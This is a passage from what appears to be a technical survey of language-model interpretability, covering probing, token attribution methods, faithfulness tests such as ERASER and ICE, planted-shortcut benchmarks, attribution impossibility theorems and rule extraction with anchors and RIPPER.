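With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three experiments, so those drops are not evidence that BERT uses the property. Tests with the newer methods confirm that BERT uses all three properties, but much less than the 2020 figures suggest. For grammatical relations, the loss is 7 to 15 points instead of 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had no data for phrase boundaries, but the earlier result for them is less vulnerable to the problem with INLP because it removed few directions and did no damage.

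*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores such interventions on completeness (how fully they change the property) and selectivity (here, how well they preserve other properties). The overall score is the harmonic mean, $2CS/(C+S)$, so an intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but scores zero. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) used these measures on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a much smaller one. Its new method had perfect completeness and nearly always the best overall score. However, the scores come from probes, so they can miss information those probes can't detect.

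A model can also use information too weakly to change its answer. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) examined emotion in recorded speech. Probes could detect it in parts of the vectors that the model's final readout doesn't draw on directly. Replacing those parts with ones from a recording with a different emotion affected the rate of changed answers by at most 0.021. In one model, replacing them in the middle layers shifted the logits towards the new emotion by 0.19, but this was rarely enough to change the answer. The same could happen with a pronoun if the gender of "bat" raised the logit of "sie" without lifting it above that of "es".

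### Recovering a word that contributed little

Brunner and colleagues obtained two results for BERT that seem to conflict. A linear probe correctly identified the input token at a given position from that position's last-layer vector 93% of the time. But when they measured contributions with gradients, that token typically contributed only 10.7% to the vector.

The probe only had to pick the right token from those in the same text, 58 on average, which is easier than picking from BERT's whole vocabulary. If all 58 tokens contributed equally, each would supply 1.7%, so the 10.7% contribution is about six times an equal share. In the last two layers, the token at the same position was still the largest single contributor in 70% of cases.

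A probe can also perfectly decode information that contributes little to a vector. Suppose the vector at "bat" is (1, 9) and the vector at "attic" is (−1, 9), where the first entry comes from the word itself and the second from the context. The word supplies only a tenth of the total absolute value, but the sign of the first entry always identifies the word. A linear probe can give the second entry zero weight, however large that entry is.

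In BERT, another token contributed more in 30% of cases, but the probe failed in only 7%. The probe must therefore have recovered the right token in at least 23% of cases even though another token had contributed more.

The two figures measure different things, and neither is the proportion of the word that remains in the vector. The gradient measures how sensitive the vector is to small changes in the token, and other methods give different figures. ALTI+'s estimates for translation encoders, for example, are much higher. Word order may also have helped the probe reach 93%, because the input vectors it had to match included a code for position. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the result, since earlier work found that BERT discards much of its positional information after the third layer.

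In the pronoun example, a low contribution from "bat" doesn't rule out that the gender of "bat" reached the vector at "it". Gender is little information, so a slight shift in a consistent direction could be enough to encode it.

### Where the information is and which words supplied it

A probe can find the gender in a particular layer, but it can't show which word the gender came from. Attribution can identify "bat" as a source without showing whether the model took its gender, its number or something else.

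*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* combined probing with attribution to study grammatical number. In "The pictures of Martha … not disgust Anne", the missing verb should be plural because "pictures" is plural. Probes measured how easily this information could be extracted from the vector at the gap in each layer. The paper then compared the results with the score each attribution method gave "pictures" in the same layer. The correlation across layers was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.10 for raw attention and −0.96 for gradient times input. In a version of BERT trained further on the task, the information became noticeably easier to extract at layers 4 and 9, where Value Zeroing also gave "pictures" a higher score.

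The paper takes the negative correlation as evidence that gradients are unreliable for analysing individual layers. A simpler explanation may be that once the vector at the gap contains the number, the prediction no longer depends on the vector at "pictures", so the gradient there should fall as the probe improves. Both methods could be right, because Value Zeroing measures what a layer moves between positions, whereas the gradient measures how much the rest of the model still depends on each position.

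A property may also matter most at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to find. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing its broad part of speech harmed prediction most around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could extract that information accurately only towards the last layers. These experiments used INLP, so they would be worth repeating with the more precise methods.

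Information that seems unused at one token may be used at a later one. In a decoder-only translator, the vector at "bat" could contain the noun's German gender even though the next English word doesn't depend on it, because the German pronoun will. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) investigates how such features arise by retraining small transformers on the same data in the same order and recording which training signals built up each feature. To check whether the gender at "bat" is unused, we would have to remove it there and see whether the later pronoun "sie" changes.

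## How reliable the methods are

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues show in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) that attribution methods can give opposite answers about the same word. In one film review, "eastwood" got the highest score of any word from gradient size, the lowest from gradient times input and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names couldn't tell from these scores whether it did. Researchers test such methods either by removing the words that a method ranks highest and measuring how the prediction changes, or by constructing cases where they already know which words the model used.

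### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most removal tests are versions of two measures from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. If *R* is the set of tokens that a method ranks highest and *y* is the model's original prediction, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid R \text{ alone})$$

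A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the prediction gets worse when the highlighted tokens are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that those tokens alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

The two invented cases about bats show why both are necessary. In one, either mention of "bat" is enough to put "sie" ahead of "er" by 4. In the other, the model needs both "bat" and "flew". If "sie" and "er" are the only possible outputs, the probability of "sie" is 0.98 with enough evidence and 0.50 without it.

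| Case | Tokens in *R* | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either "bat" is enough | One "bat" | 0 | 0 |
| Either "bat" is enough | Both | 0.48 | 0 |
| "bat" and "flew" are both needed | "bat" | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| "bat" and "flew" are both needed | Both | 0.48 | 0 |

An explanation that leaves out the other "bat" still has perfect sufficiency, so researchers can detect the omission only from its comprehensiveness. They need sufficiency to detect a missing "flew", because leaving that word out doesn't lower comprehensiveness. Researchers usually average the results over several sizes of *R*, so that a method doesn't fail just because the cut-off separated two redundant words.

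### Text unlike anything in training

With both measures, as with other kinds of ablation, the prediction may change because the altered text is strange rather than because useful words are missing. Hooker and colleagues raised this problem in 2019. A large fall in probability is therefore weak evidence for an explanation unless we know how far the probability falls when we remove other words.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) scored sentences in the written reasoning of ten large models on six tasks, once with ERASER's measures and once against random selections of the same size. The two approaches disagreed in 53 of 120 combinations of model, task and measure, and in 49 of those 53 only ERASER's result was favourable. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 on film reviews, but its explanations beat only 20% of the random selections, because removing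 almost anything would have damaged the output.

### Keeping more words

Some newer tests use each score as a probability, so that a token with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of staying in the text. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but Huang and Chan noticed that it favours methods with high scores overall, because the expected number of words that stay is the sum of the scores. On long film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. The random scores also did better on this test's version of sufficiency, where higher is better (0.132 against 0.089).

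Their remedy is to raise every score to the same power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 keep 1.26 words on average. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which keep 1.8. The ranking of the words stays the same, and two methods with the same π now keep the same number of words on average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results.

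After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both models tested, as they should. But on comprehensiveness, random scores for Llama averaged 0.779, higher than raw attention (0.768), Value Zeroing (0.766) and ReAGent, a method that replaces words with the help of a second model (0.761). Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the highest average, 0.919. These averages depend heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which every method scored several times as high as on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention would each average 0.57, Grad-ELLM 0.55 and random scores 0.50.

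On short film reviews, most methods beat random scores at sufficiency only when about half or more of the words stayed in the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods ranked the top words in the wrong order.

When researchers remove a word to test an attribution method, they can let the model recompute its attention weights or hold the weights at their original values. Recomputing them shows how the model would react to the altered text, while holding them fixed isolates the effect of losing the word's content. Fixed weights probably favour methods that treat attention as constant, such as ALTI-Logit, so results from the two versions of the test aren't interchangeable.

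### Changing the way words disappear

ICE stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation, and its main purpose is to check whether a verdict survives a change in how words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty keep the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest. They either delete the rest or replace them with tokens from other texts, leaving out tokens that would give away the label. They then calculate how much of the original prediction remains:

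$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

where *s* is the model's score for its prediction. Finally, they do the same with 50 random sets of equally many tokens. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance.

In Basu and Chakraborty's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, which keeps 0.22 of that difference, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. The win rate is 92%. If other words fill the gaps, the score is 0.61, retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate falls to 68%. They label the second result "weakly faithful", although by their own thresholds a win rate above 60% is faithful.

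They tested averaged attention and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. These are some of the win rates:

| Model and task | Method | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, inference | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, inference | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
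| Qwen 2.5, inference | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

For Llama on inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), attention scores slightly above gradients under deletion but far below them under replacement. This 44-point drop is the largest found. On short texts the median difference was only 1.7 points, but in 5 of the 28 comparisons for attention, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold for evidence of faithfulness.

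With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method did worse than choosing words at random. Fourteen of those 18 involved gradients, which often gave their highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Some of the 18 were only about a point below 50%, which is closer to useless than misleading, but detecting either problem requires a random baseline.

Other details mattered as much as the choice between deletion and replacement. On film reviews, attention's win rate was 12.9% when the researchers masked words in GPT-2's input with a marker for unknown words, compared with 59.8% when they deleted the words. Rewording the prompt could also reverse the ranking of the methods. Attention scored 72.7% and gradients 62.0% with a standard prompt, but a shorter prompt put gradients ahead, at 55.2% to 43.4%.

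Basu and Chakraborty recommend treating agreement between two kinds of removal as strong evidence and disagreement as uncertainty. This is sensible, but they offer little evidence for it. In four cases where gradients had clearly picked the wrong words, both kinds of removal gave a win rate of 0%. Basu and Chakraborty also cite two "genuinely faithful" cases, but the main evidence that these are faithful seems to be their high win rates.

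### Training on masked text

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs argue that a removal test is valid only if the model's training included the altered inputs. They propose training a model for which missing words are normal, instead of adjusting the test. Their model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring hidden tokens. For each block of text, training picks a random proportion between 0 and 1 and replaces about that share of the tokens with a mask marker. The model therefore sees contexts with none, some or all of the tokens hidden, and the marker comes to mean that the position holds no information.

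Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the change in the logit when the marker replaces the token. But they calculate scores with integrated gradients, using the marker's embedding as the baseline, which can give a different answer, as it did for the two mentions of "bat". They also describe the path from the marker to the word as a series of states that the model was trained on. This is true only of the two ends of the path, because each token in training was either present or masked, never partway between.

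The proposal still removes the most obvious objection to masking, at least for models trained this way. Such training also seems practical, since Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. F-Fidelity, an evaluation method, instead fine-tunes an existing model on altered inputs before testing explanations of it. Basu and Chakraborty object that this tests a different model from the one people use. That objection doesn't apply to Steerling-8B, which people would use as it was trained.

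### Finding the subject of a verb

Methods can also be tested without removing anything, by using examples where the right answer is known. Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. They used each method to explain why the model preferred, say, "are" to "is", and checked how highly the method ranked the subject. The score is again the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the subject always comes first. They scored only cases where the model had chosen the right form.

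| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP with constant attention | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient size | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
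| Random | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

No method performs best on every model. ALTI-Logit does best on GPT-2, and AttnLRP does best on Llama by a wide margin. Plain gradients do slightly better than AttnLRP on the smaller BERT model but no better than chance on the larger Llama. Arras and colleagues can't explain these differences, since the models have mostly similar components. In the Llama examples they inspected, ALTI-Logit also gave a lot of credit to the start-of-text marker. This may be partly because multiplying shares across a decoder's layers favours early tokens.

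The BERT results also conflict with a removal test by You and colleagues, who masked single words in short film reviews. In that test, LRP with constant attention matched the effects of masking much better than AttnLRP did, but here AttnLRP ranks the subject higher. The tasks differ, so both results could be right, but they support different choices of method for BERT.

A method can rank the subject highly and still place most of its positive relevance on other words. On the smaller Llama, AttnLRP placed only 39% of its positive relevance on the subject. Arras and colleagues also tested whether the sign alone separates the subject (positive) from all other words (zero or negative). Most methods did worse than random scores. They conclude that this was a bad test, because other words can legitimately support the right verb form.

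Answer keys can contain mistakes. In an earlier benchmark, Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. In "The bats sleep while the cat hunts", they would have marked "bats" as the word that determines "hunts", and a method that correctly highlighted "cat" would have lost points. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small with those labels and 0.81 with the labels corrected by Arras and colleagues. They also discarded some invalid and trivial sentences, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. They found the subjects with an automatic parser, which also makes some errors.

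### Planted shortcuts

Even perfect labels would identify only the word that the model should have used. In "Both bats in the attic are asleep", a model could choose "are" because of "Both" and ignore "bats". Counting only correct predictions doesn't help, since "Both" also leads to the correct answer. Basu and Chakraborty found further reason for doubt. They compared win rates with how closely each explanation matched the words people had marked, and the correlation was below 0.04 in all three models they checked.

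Bastings and colleagues avoid this problem by planting the answer. They take a dataset of film reviews or online comments and add 20% more examples, each containing invented tokens that determine the label. They used three kinds of rule:

- A single token gives the label, for example "#0" for negative and "#1" for positive.
- The token gives the label only if another special token is also present.
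- Both tokens are present and their order gives the label, so "#0 … #1" is negative and "#1 … #0" is positive.

When a rule involves two invented tokens, the researchers also insert one of the two alone into some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the model can't treat every text with an invented token as a special case.

They then check that the model follows the rule. On test texts that all contain the shortcut, BERT averaged 99.9% accuracy, while a BERT model trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. No other words in those texts could have revealed the label, so the model must have relied on the planted tokens. The results were similar when the planted label contradicted the review. Accuracy on the original data fell by at most 0.6 points, so the models had still learned the real task.

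A good method should put the planted tokens at the top of its ranking. If it ranks the two tokens of a rule first and fourth, its precision is 0.5, because only one of its top two tokens is correct. A developer would have to read four tokens to find both.

Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on these simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Small choices could change the result, such as whether to compute attributions from the logit or the probability, how to reduce a gradient vector to one number, or which baseline to use for integrated gradients. A claim that gradients work or that integrated gradients fail therefore means little without these details.

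Planting shortcuts addresses the objection about grammatical subjects as well as any test can. But a rule that depends on one or two tokens is easy to detect, and a method that finds "#0" might still do badly when twenty ordinary words each contribute a little. The experiments also covered only classifiers, not models that generate text.

### Which passage did the answer come from?

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) evaluate explanations of text generation using cases where it is known which context the model used. They first ask a model a question without any context, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and the model answers "Newport" from memory. Then they add a false passage that places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must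 have used the passage. If they add a second passage that names Calgary, the answer also shows which passage the model used.

The tests covered four methods on five models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Single-token ablation replaces each token with a padding marker. Integrated gradients uses a text made entirely of padding as its baseline. The attention method takes the weights of one influential head in the last layer. MechLight, which Sun and colleagues developed, searches all layers for the head that most favours the model's answer over the alternative, and uses that head's attention weights.

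To find out how informative the explanations are, they tried to predict the source of each answer, *Y*, from the five highest scores, *X*, and measured how much of the uncertainty these scores removed:

$$\frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 if the scores provide no information about the source and 1 if they fully determine it.

| Method | Passage or memory? | Which of two passages? |
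|---|---|---|
| Single-token ablation | 19.8% | 17.9% |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 24.9% |
| Integrated gradients and attention | About 9% | Lower than the other two |

Even the best methods removed at most a quarter of the uncertainty. Ablation's results varied widely between models and datasets. All the methods did better when the passage was about an unrelated subject.

Sun and colleagues conclude that MechLight is the best method overall, but it may have had an unfair advantage. It uses one kind of head when the model answered from the passage and another when it answered from memory. The two kinds could attend differently whatever the text contains, so their scores might indicate the source only because the source determined which heads were used.

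With two long passages, the methods' scores also depended on position. Ablation and integrated gradients tended to score the later passage higher, while attention and MechLight tended to score the earlier one higher. Swapping the passages didn't remove the pattern, so it doesn't come from their content. The models may depend more on certain positions, but methods applied to the same models show opposite biases, so at least some of the bias probably comes from the methods.

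Accuracy fell as the passages got longer. On one dataset, whose passages averaged almost 600 tokens, all four methods often failed to rank the answer word in their top ten. Sun and colleagues read 200 cases in which the model had copied its answer from the passage but a method's top five tokens did not include it. The methods had instead highlighted punctuation and common words, names near the answer, or words in the question such as "who".

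Integrated gradients did surprisingly well at locating the answer word. With a single conflicting passage, its median reciprocal rank was 0.310, second to MechLight's 0.345 and ahead of ablation's 0.175. But it was nearly useless for telling which source the model had used. The method may highlight an obvious candidate such as "Ankara" whether or not the model relies on that word.

Removal tests didn't expose this failure. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with one long passage, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness score of 811, close to ablation's 816 and far above MechLight's 691. Sun and colleagues define these scores as average differences in log-probability, but the numbers are much too large for that, so only their order is useful. They call the contrast surprising in one place but suggest in another that removal scores and usefulness go together, which fits the result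 for ablation but not for integrated gradients.

The verdict on integrated gradients may also be too harsh. Sun and colleagues averaged the gradient at only 10 points along the path, while Bastings and colleagues used 100 or 1,000. Padding is also a doubtful baseline. In Basu and Chakraborty's test of GPT-2, attention's win rate was only 13.4% when words were replaced with padding, and they treat such inputs as broken. Padding might also help explain why ablation was so unstable.

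### What a set of scores can't reveal

Some problems with integrated gradients would remain even with a better baseline or more points on the path. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on all attribution methods with two properties that people usually consider advantages.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline μ:

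$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mu}\, f(x')$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients is linear in this sense, and so is SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

Suppose we want to know how the output responds when one input moves a limited distance from its present value, for instance whether it rises or falls. We choose between two hypotheses by looking only at the scores. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

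$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which also equals 1. In the worst case, then, the scores are no help at all.

With a single input, it is easy to see why. Completeness forces the score to equal the difference between the outputs at two points, whatever happens elsewhere. Take a baseline of 0 and a present value of 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Close to 2 |
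|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 · min(1, *x*) | 0 | 4 | 4 | Flat |
| 2*x* | 0 | 4 | 4 | Rising |
| Rises to 6 at *x* = 1.5, then falls | 0 | 4 | 4 | Falling |

The score is 4 in every row, so we can't use it to predict the effect of a small change. Functions that respond the same way to a small change can also have different scores. Near 2, a function that is 4 everywhere behaves just like the one in the top row, but its score is 0.

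The theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range we are asking about, as an all-zero baseline normally does. The class of possible models must also be able to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple piecewise linear function outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

The theorem doesn't show that the scores are uninformative for every trained network, because training might never produce the awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether each method could predict if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all the tests. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every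 method was close to chance on images. Bilodeau and colleagues didn't test text, where the question is usually about replacing a whole word.

The theorem doesn't apply in several cases. If the model is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. If the change is small enough, the gradient correctly predicts its effect, because that is what a gradient measures. LRP and ALTI-Logit divide up the logit without comparing it to a baseline, so they aren't complete in the required sense and the proof doesn't cover them. But a share of the logit doesn't show what would happen after a change either, so their exemption isn't evidence in their favour.

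The surest escape is to make the change and run the model. If a random change within the range exposes the model's sensitivity with probability *q*, then *n* random trials find it with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each trial has a 5% chance of detecting an effect (*q* = 0.05), 45 trials are enough to detect it 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs change together. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example of a watermark that covers ten pixels, a reliable answer takes about 20,000 runs. Testing a single pronoun, though, can take only one more translation, with "bat" replaced by "dog".

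*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which concerns models trained more than once. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one. No ranking of the inputs can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every input in order. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable, but it no longer orders the inputs that overlap. If a text mentions "bat" twice, one training run might produce a model that uses the first mention, and another run a model that uses the second. A faithful map would then have to change after retraining, even if every translation stayed the same.

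## From token scores to human-readable rules

A rule such as "the model pronounces 'c' as /s/ before 'e'" is more useful than a heat map and easier to test, because it also covers words that nobody has tried yet. If the model pronounces one of those words differently, the rule is wrong. A heat map describes a single prediction, so no later prediction can contradict it.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define two measures for a rule *A* that explains why a model *f* gave its output for an input *x*:

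$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } A\big), \qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P(z \text{ meets } A)$$

Here *z* is a random input similar to *x*. Precision is how often the model gives the predicted output when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies at all. A related measure, recall, is the share of cases with a given output where the rule applies.

Fidelity measures how well a whole set of rules reproduces the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. The simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the rules and the model agree. High fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because rules can match a model's outputs even if the model computes them differently.

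### A rule for the letter "c"

Take an invented transformer that converts English spelling into sounds. It reads "c" as /s/ before "e", "i" or "y" and as /k/ nearly everywhere else, but we don't know that yet. We start by collecting attributions for many words. The scores below measure how much a letter raises the margin of /s/ over /k/ when the model pronounces the "c":

| Word | Sound of "c" | Next letter | Its score | Highest score among the other letters |
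|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell | /s/ | e | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| face | /s/ | e | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| city | /s/ | i | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| cake | /k/ | a | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| music | /k/ | none | – | 0.2 |

The first three words fit two different rules. The model might choose /s/ when the next letter is "e" or "i", or when the word contains one of those letters anywhere. "Cake" and "music" rule out the second, because "cake" contains an "e" and "music" contains an "i", but both get /k/. After adding words such as "cycle", we can propose that the model chooses /s/ when the next letter is "e", "i" or "y", and /k/ otherwise.

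The model may have memorised the sounds of common words, so we test the rule on invented ones. The rule predicts /s/ for "dacet" and "cympol", and /k/ for "cadlet" and "doncup". We also edit single letters. Changing "cat" to "cet" should switch the sound to /s/, but changing "cake" to "caky" should not, because the new "y" doesn't directly follow the "c".

Invented words have to look like ordinary ones in every other respect. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested models of Spanish inflection on invented verbs with consonant alternations that don't exist in Spanish. When a model failed, it was hard to tell whether it had missed the verb pattern or the unfamiliar consonants had caused the error.

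Suppose we then try 1,000 new dictionary words with one "c" each. In 300 of them the next letter is "e", "i" or "y", and the model outputs /s/ for 285. The first half of the rule therefore has a coverage of 30% and a precision of 95%. The model outputs /k/ for 623 of the other 700 words, so the fidelity of the whole rule is (285 + 623)/1,000, or 90.8%. Most of the failures are words like "chin". There are 70 words with "ch", and the model gives 63 of them the sound in "chin" and the other 7 the /k/ in "chorus". With a separate rule for "ch", the rules match the model on those 63 words but no longer match it on the 7, which raises fidelity to 96.4%.

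We have to check the rule against the model's output, not a dictionary. If the rule predicts that "cello" starts with /s/ and the model pronounces it that way, the rule describes the model correctly, even though the pronunciation is wrong in English.

### What the scores leave out

A score of 3.1 for the "e" in "cell" shows where the evidence is but not which condition the model checks. The condition could be that the next letter is "e", that the second letter of the word is "e", or that the next letter is any vowel except "a", "o" and "u". We had to guess the condition and test it on other words.

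Attribution methods also can't score letters that are absent from the input. The model outputs /k/ for the "c" in "music" because no "e", "i" or "y" follows it, which a heat map of "music" can't show. The word "otherwise" in the rule covers such cases.

Scores can also hide how pieces of evidence combine. The two earlier bat examples had the same Shapley values, but a rule would use "or" where either word is enough and "and" where the model needs both. Ribeiro and colleagues give a real example from a sentiment classifier. In "This movie is not bad", an explanation that adds up word scores gives "not" a positive score. A reader might then expect "not" to be positive in other reviews, but it isn't positive in "not good".

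### Inducing rules from attributions

A rule-learning program can find rules automatically from the attribution scores for many texts. Murdoch and Szlam (2017) described an early version of this in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*. They collected phrases that were consistently important to an LSTM's output and used them to build a simple classifier that approximated that output.

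Such a classifier doesn't combine phrases. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) wanted rules that do combine them, to explain a small network that sorted newsgroup posts into space, medicine, electronics and cryptography. They calculated gradient times input for each word and kept only the sign: 1 if the word supported the predicted class, −1 if it counted against it and 0 if the word was absent. They then gave the 1,000 most important words to RIPPER, a program that builds if-then rules one condition at a time and prunes conditions that don't help.

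Most rules for space needed only one word, such as "orbit" or "moon". Electronics was harder, and one rule required support from "used" and the absence of eight other words, including "medication", which points to medicine, and "key", which points to cryptography. That rule was right for 36 of the 43 posts it covered. A heat map of one of these posts couldn't have shown that the missing words mattered.

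The rules had an average precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.69 and an F1 score of 0.80. But Sushil and colleagues fitted them to the same test posts they used to measure fidelity, so the F1 score may be lower on new posts. High fidelity also doesn't single out one explanation, because the rules depended on RIPPER's settings. For electronics, other rule sets that scored within 1% of the best shared only 52% of its rules on average, yet classified 94% of the posts identically.

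Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020), in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, fixed the first problem by learning rules from training texts and testing them on new ones. They also moved to LSTMs and used skip-grams, which are short word sequences that may leave out words in between. Skip-grams keep a negation such as "no … infection" together.

The method was checked on artificial medical notes with a known labelling rule. A note counted as septic if it mentioned an infection and at least two signs of inflammation, none of them negated. The first rule extracted from the most accurate LSTM was similar. It required "infection" and two signs of inflammation to be highly important, and several negating phrases to be absent.

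The table compares these rules with rules learned only from which skip-grams appear in a text. Fidelity is again an F1 score, shown here as a percentage.

| Texts | Fidelity without gradients | Rules | Fidelity with gradients | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial notes, four LSTMs | 75.7–84.3 | 26–63 | 98.2–99.97 | 2–49 |
| Real notes, including discharge notes | 61.7 | 825 | 97.9 | 16 |
| Real notes, without discharge notes | Not finished after weeks | – | 77.3 | 196 |
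| Film reviews | Not finished after weeks | – | 80.2 | 87 |

The rules for real discharge notes were useful for debugging. They showed that the classifier relied on direct mentions of sepsis, which a developer could remove from the training data.

However, the comparison probably favours the gradient-based rules, because their conditions contain information about the answer. The gradients measure support for whichever class the model predicted. In one note that the model labelled non-septic, "hyperglycemia" counted against the prediction, whereas the first extracted rule for septic notes requires it to count strongly in favour. The sign of a word's score can therefore partly reveal the model's prediction. We also can't apply such a rule to a new note without running the model and calculating its gradients, which removes one of the main advantages of using rules.

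### Anchors: searching for sufficient conditions

Ribeiro and colleagues treat the model as a black box and use no gradients. They explain a prediction with an anchor, a set of words that is enough to fix the prediction whatever the other words are. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" and "bad".

The search starts with an empty rule and adds one word at a time. To test a candidate rule, it keeps the rule's words, replaces other words with random ones of the same part of speech and similar meaning, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It tests the most promising candidates more often and keeps the ten best at each step. A rule becomes an anchor when its precision is almost certainly at least 95%, and the search returns the anchor with the largest coverage.

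According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default software instead looks for the shortest anchor, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation. Shorter rules tend to apply more often, but a rule with one rare word may cover fewer texts than a rule with two common ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues also applied anchors to a recurrent English–Portuguese translation model. The Portuguese for "this" depends on the gender of the noun, much as the German for "it" does:

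| Words in the English sentence | Word in the translation |
|---|---|
| "This", "is", "question" (feminine) | "Esta" |
| "This", "is", "problem" (masculine) | "Este" |
| "This is what", with no noun | "isso" |

These rules come much closer to explaining "sie" than a heat map does, because they state a condition and an outcome. But each rule comes from altering a single sentence, so it may not hold for very different sentences. It also doesn't predict what the model will do when the condition fails.

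In a user study, 26 students saw explanations and then predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs, or answered "I don't know". For questions about one image, they were right on 93.0% of the questions they attempted with an anchor, 57.5% with word scores and 61.5% with no explanation. They attempted only 31.9% of the questions with an anchor, but 71.5% with word scores. Multiplying accuracy by attempt rate gives about 30% correct answers overall with an anchor and 41% with word scores. Anchors seem to have helped mainly by making it clearer to students when not to guess.

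Anchors are less convincing as a description of a whole model. When Sushil and colleagues used their own implementation to select ten anchors for the film-review classifier, the rules included "if 'the' is present, negative" and "if 'a' is present, positive", which conflict on the many reviews that contain both words. Ribeiro and colleagues had acknowledged that anchors could conflict but thought it unlikely. The ten anchors had a fidelity of 70.3%, about ten points below that of the gradient-based rules.

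### Extracting automata with questions

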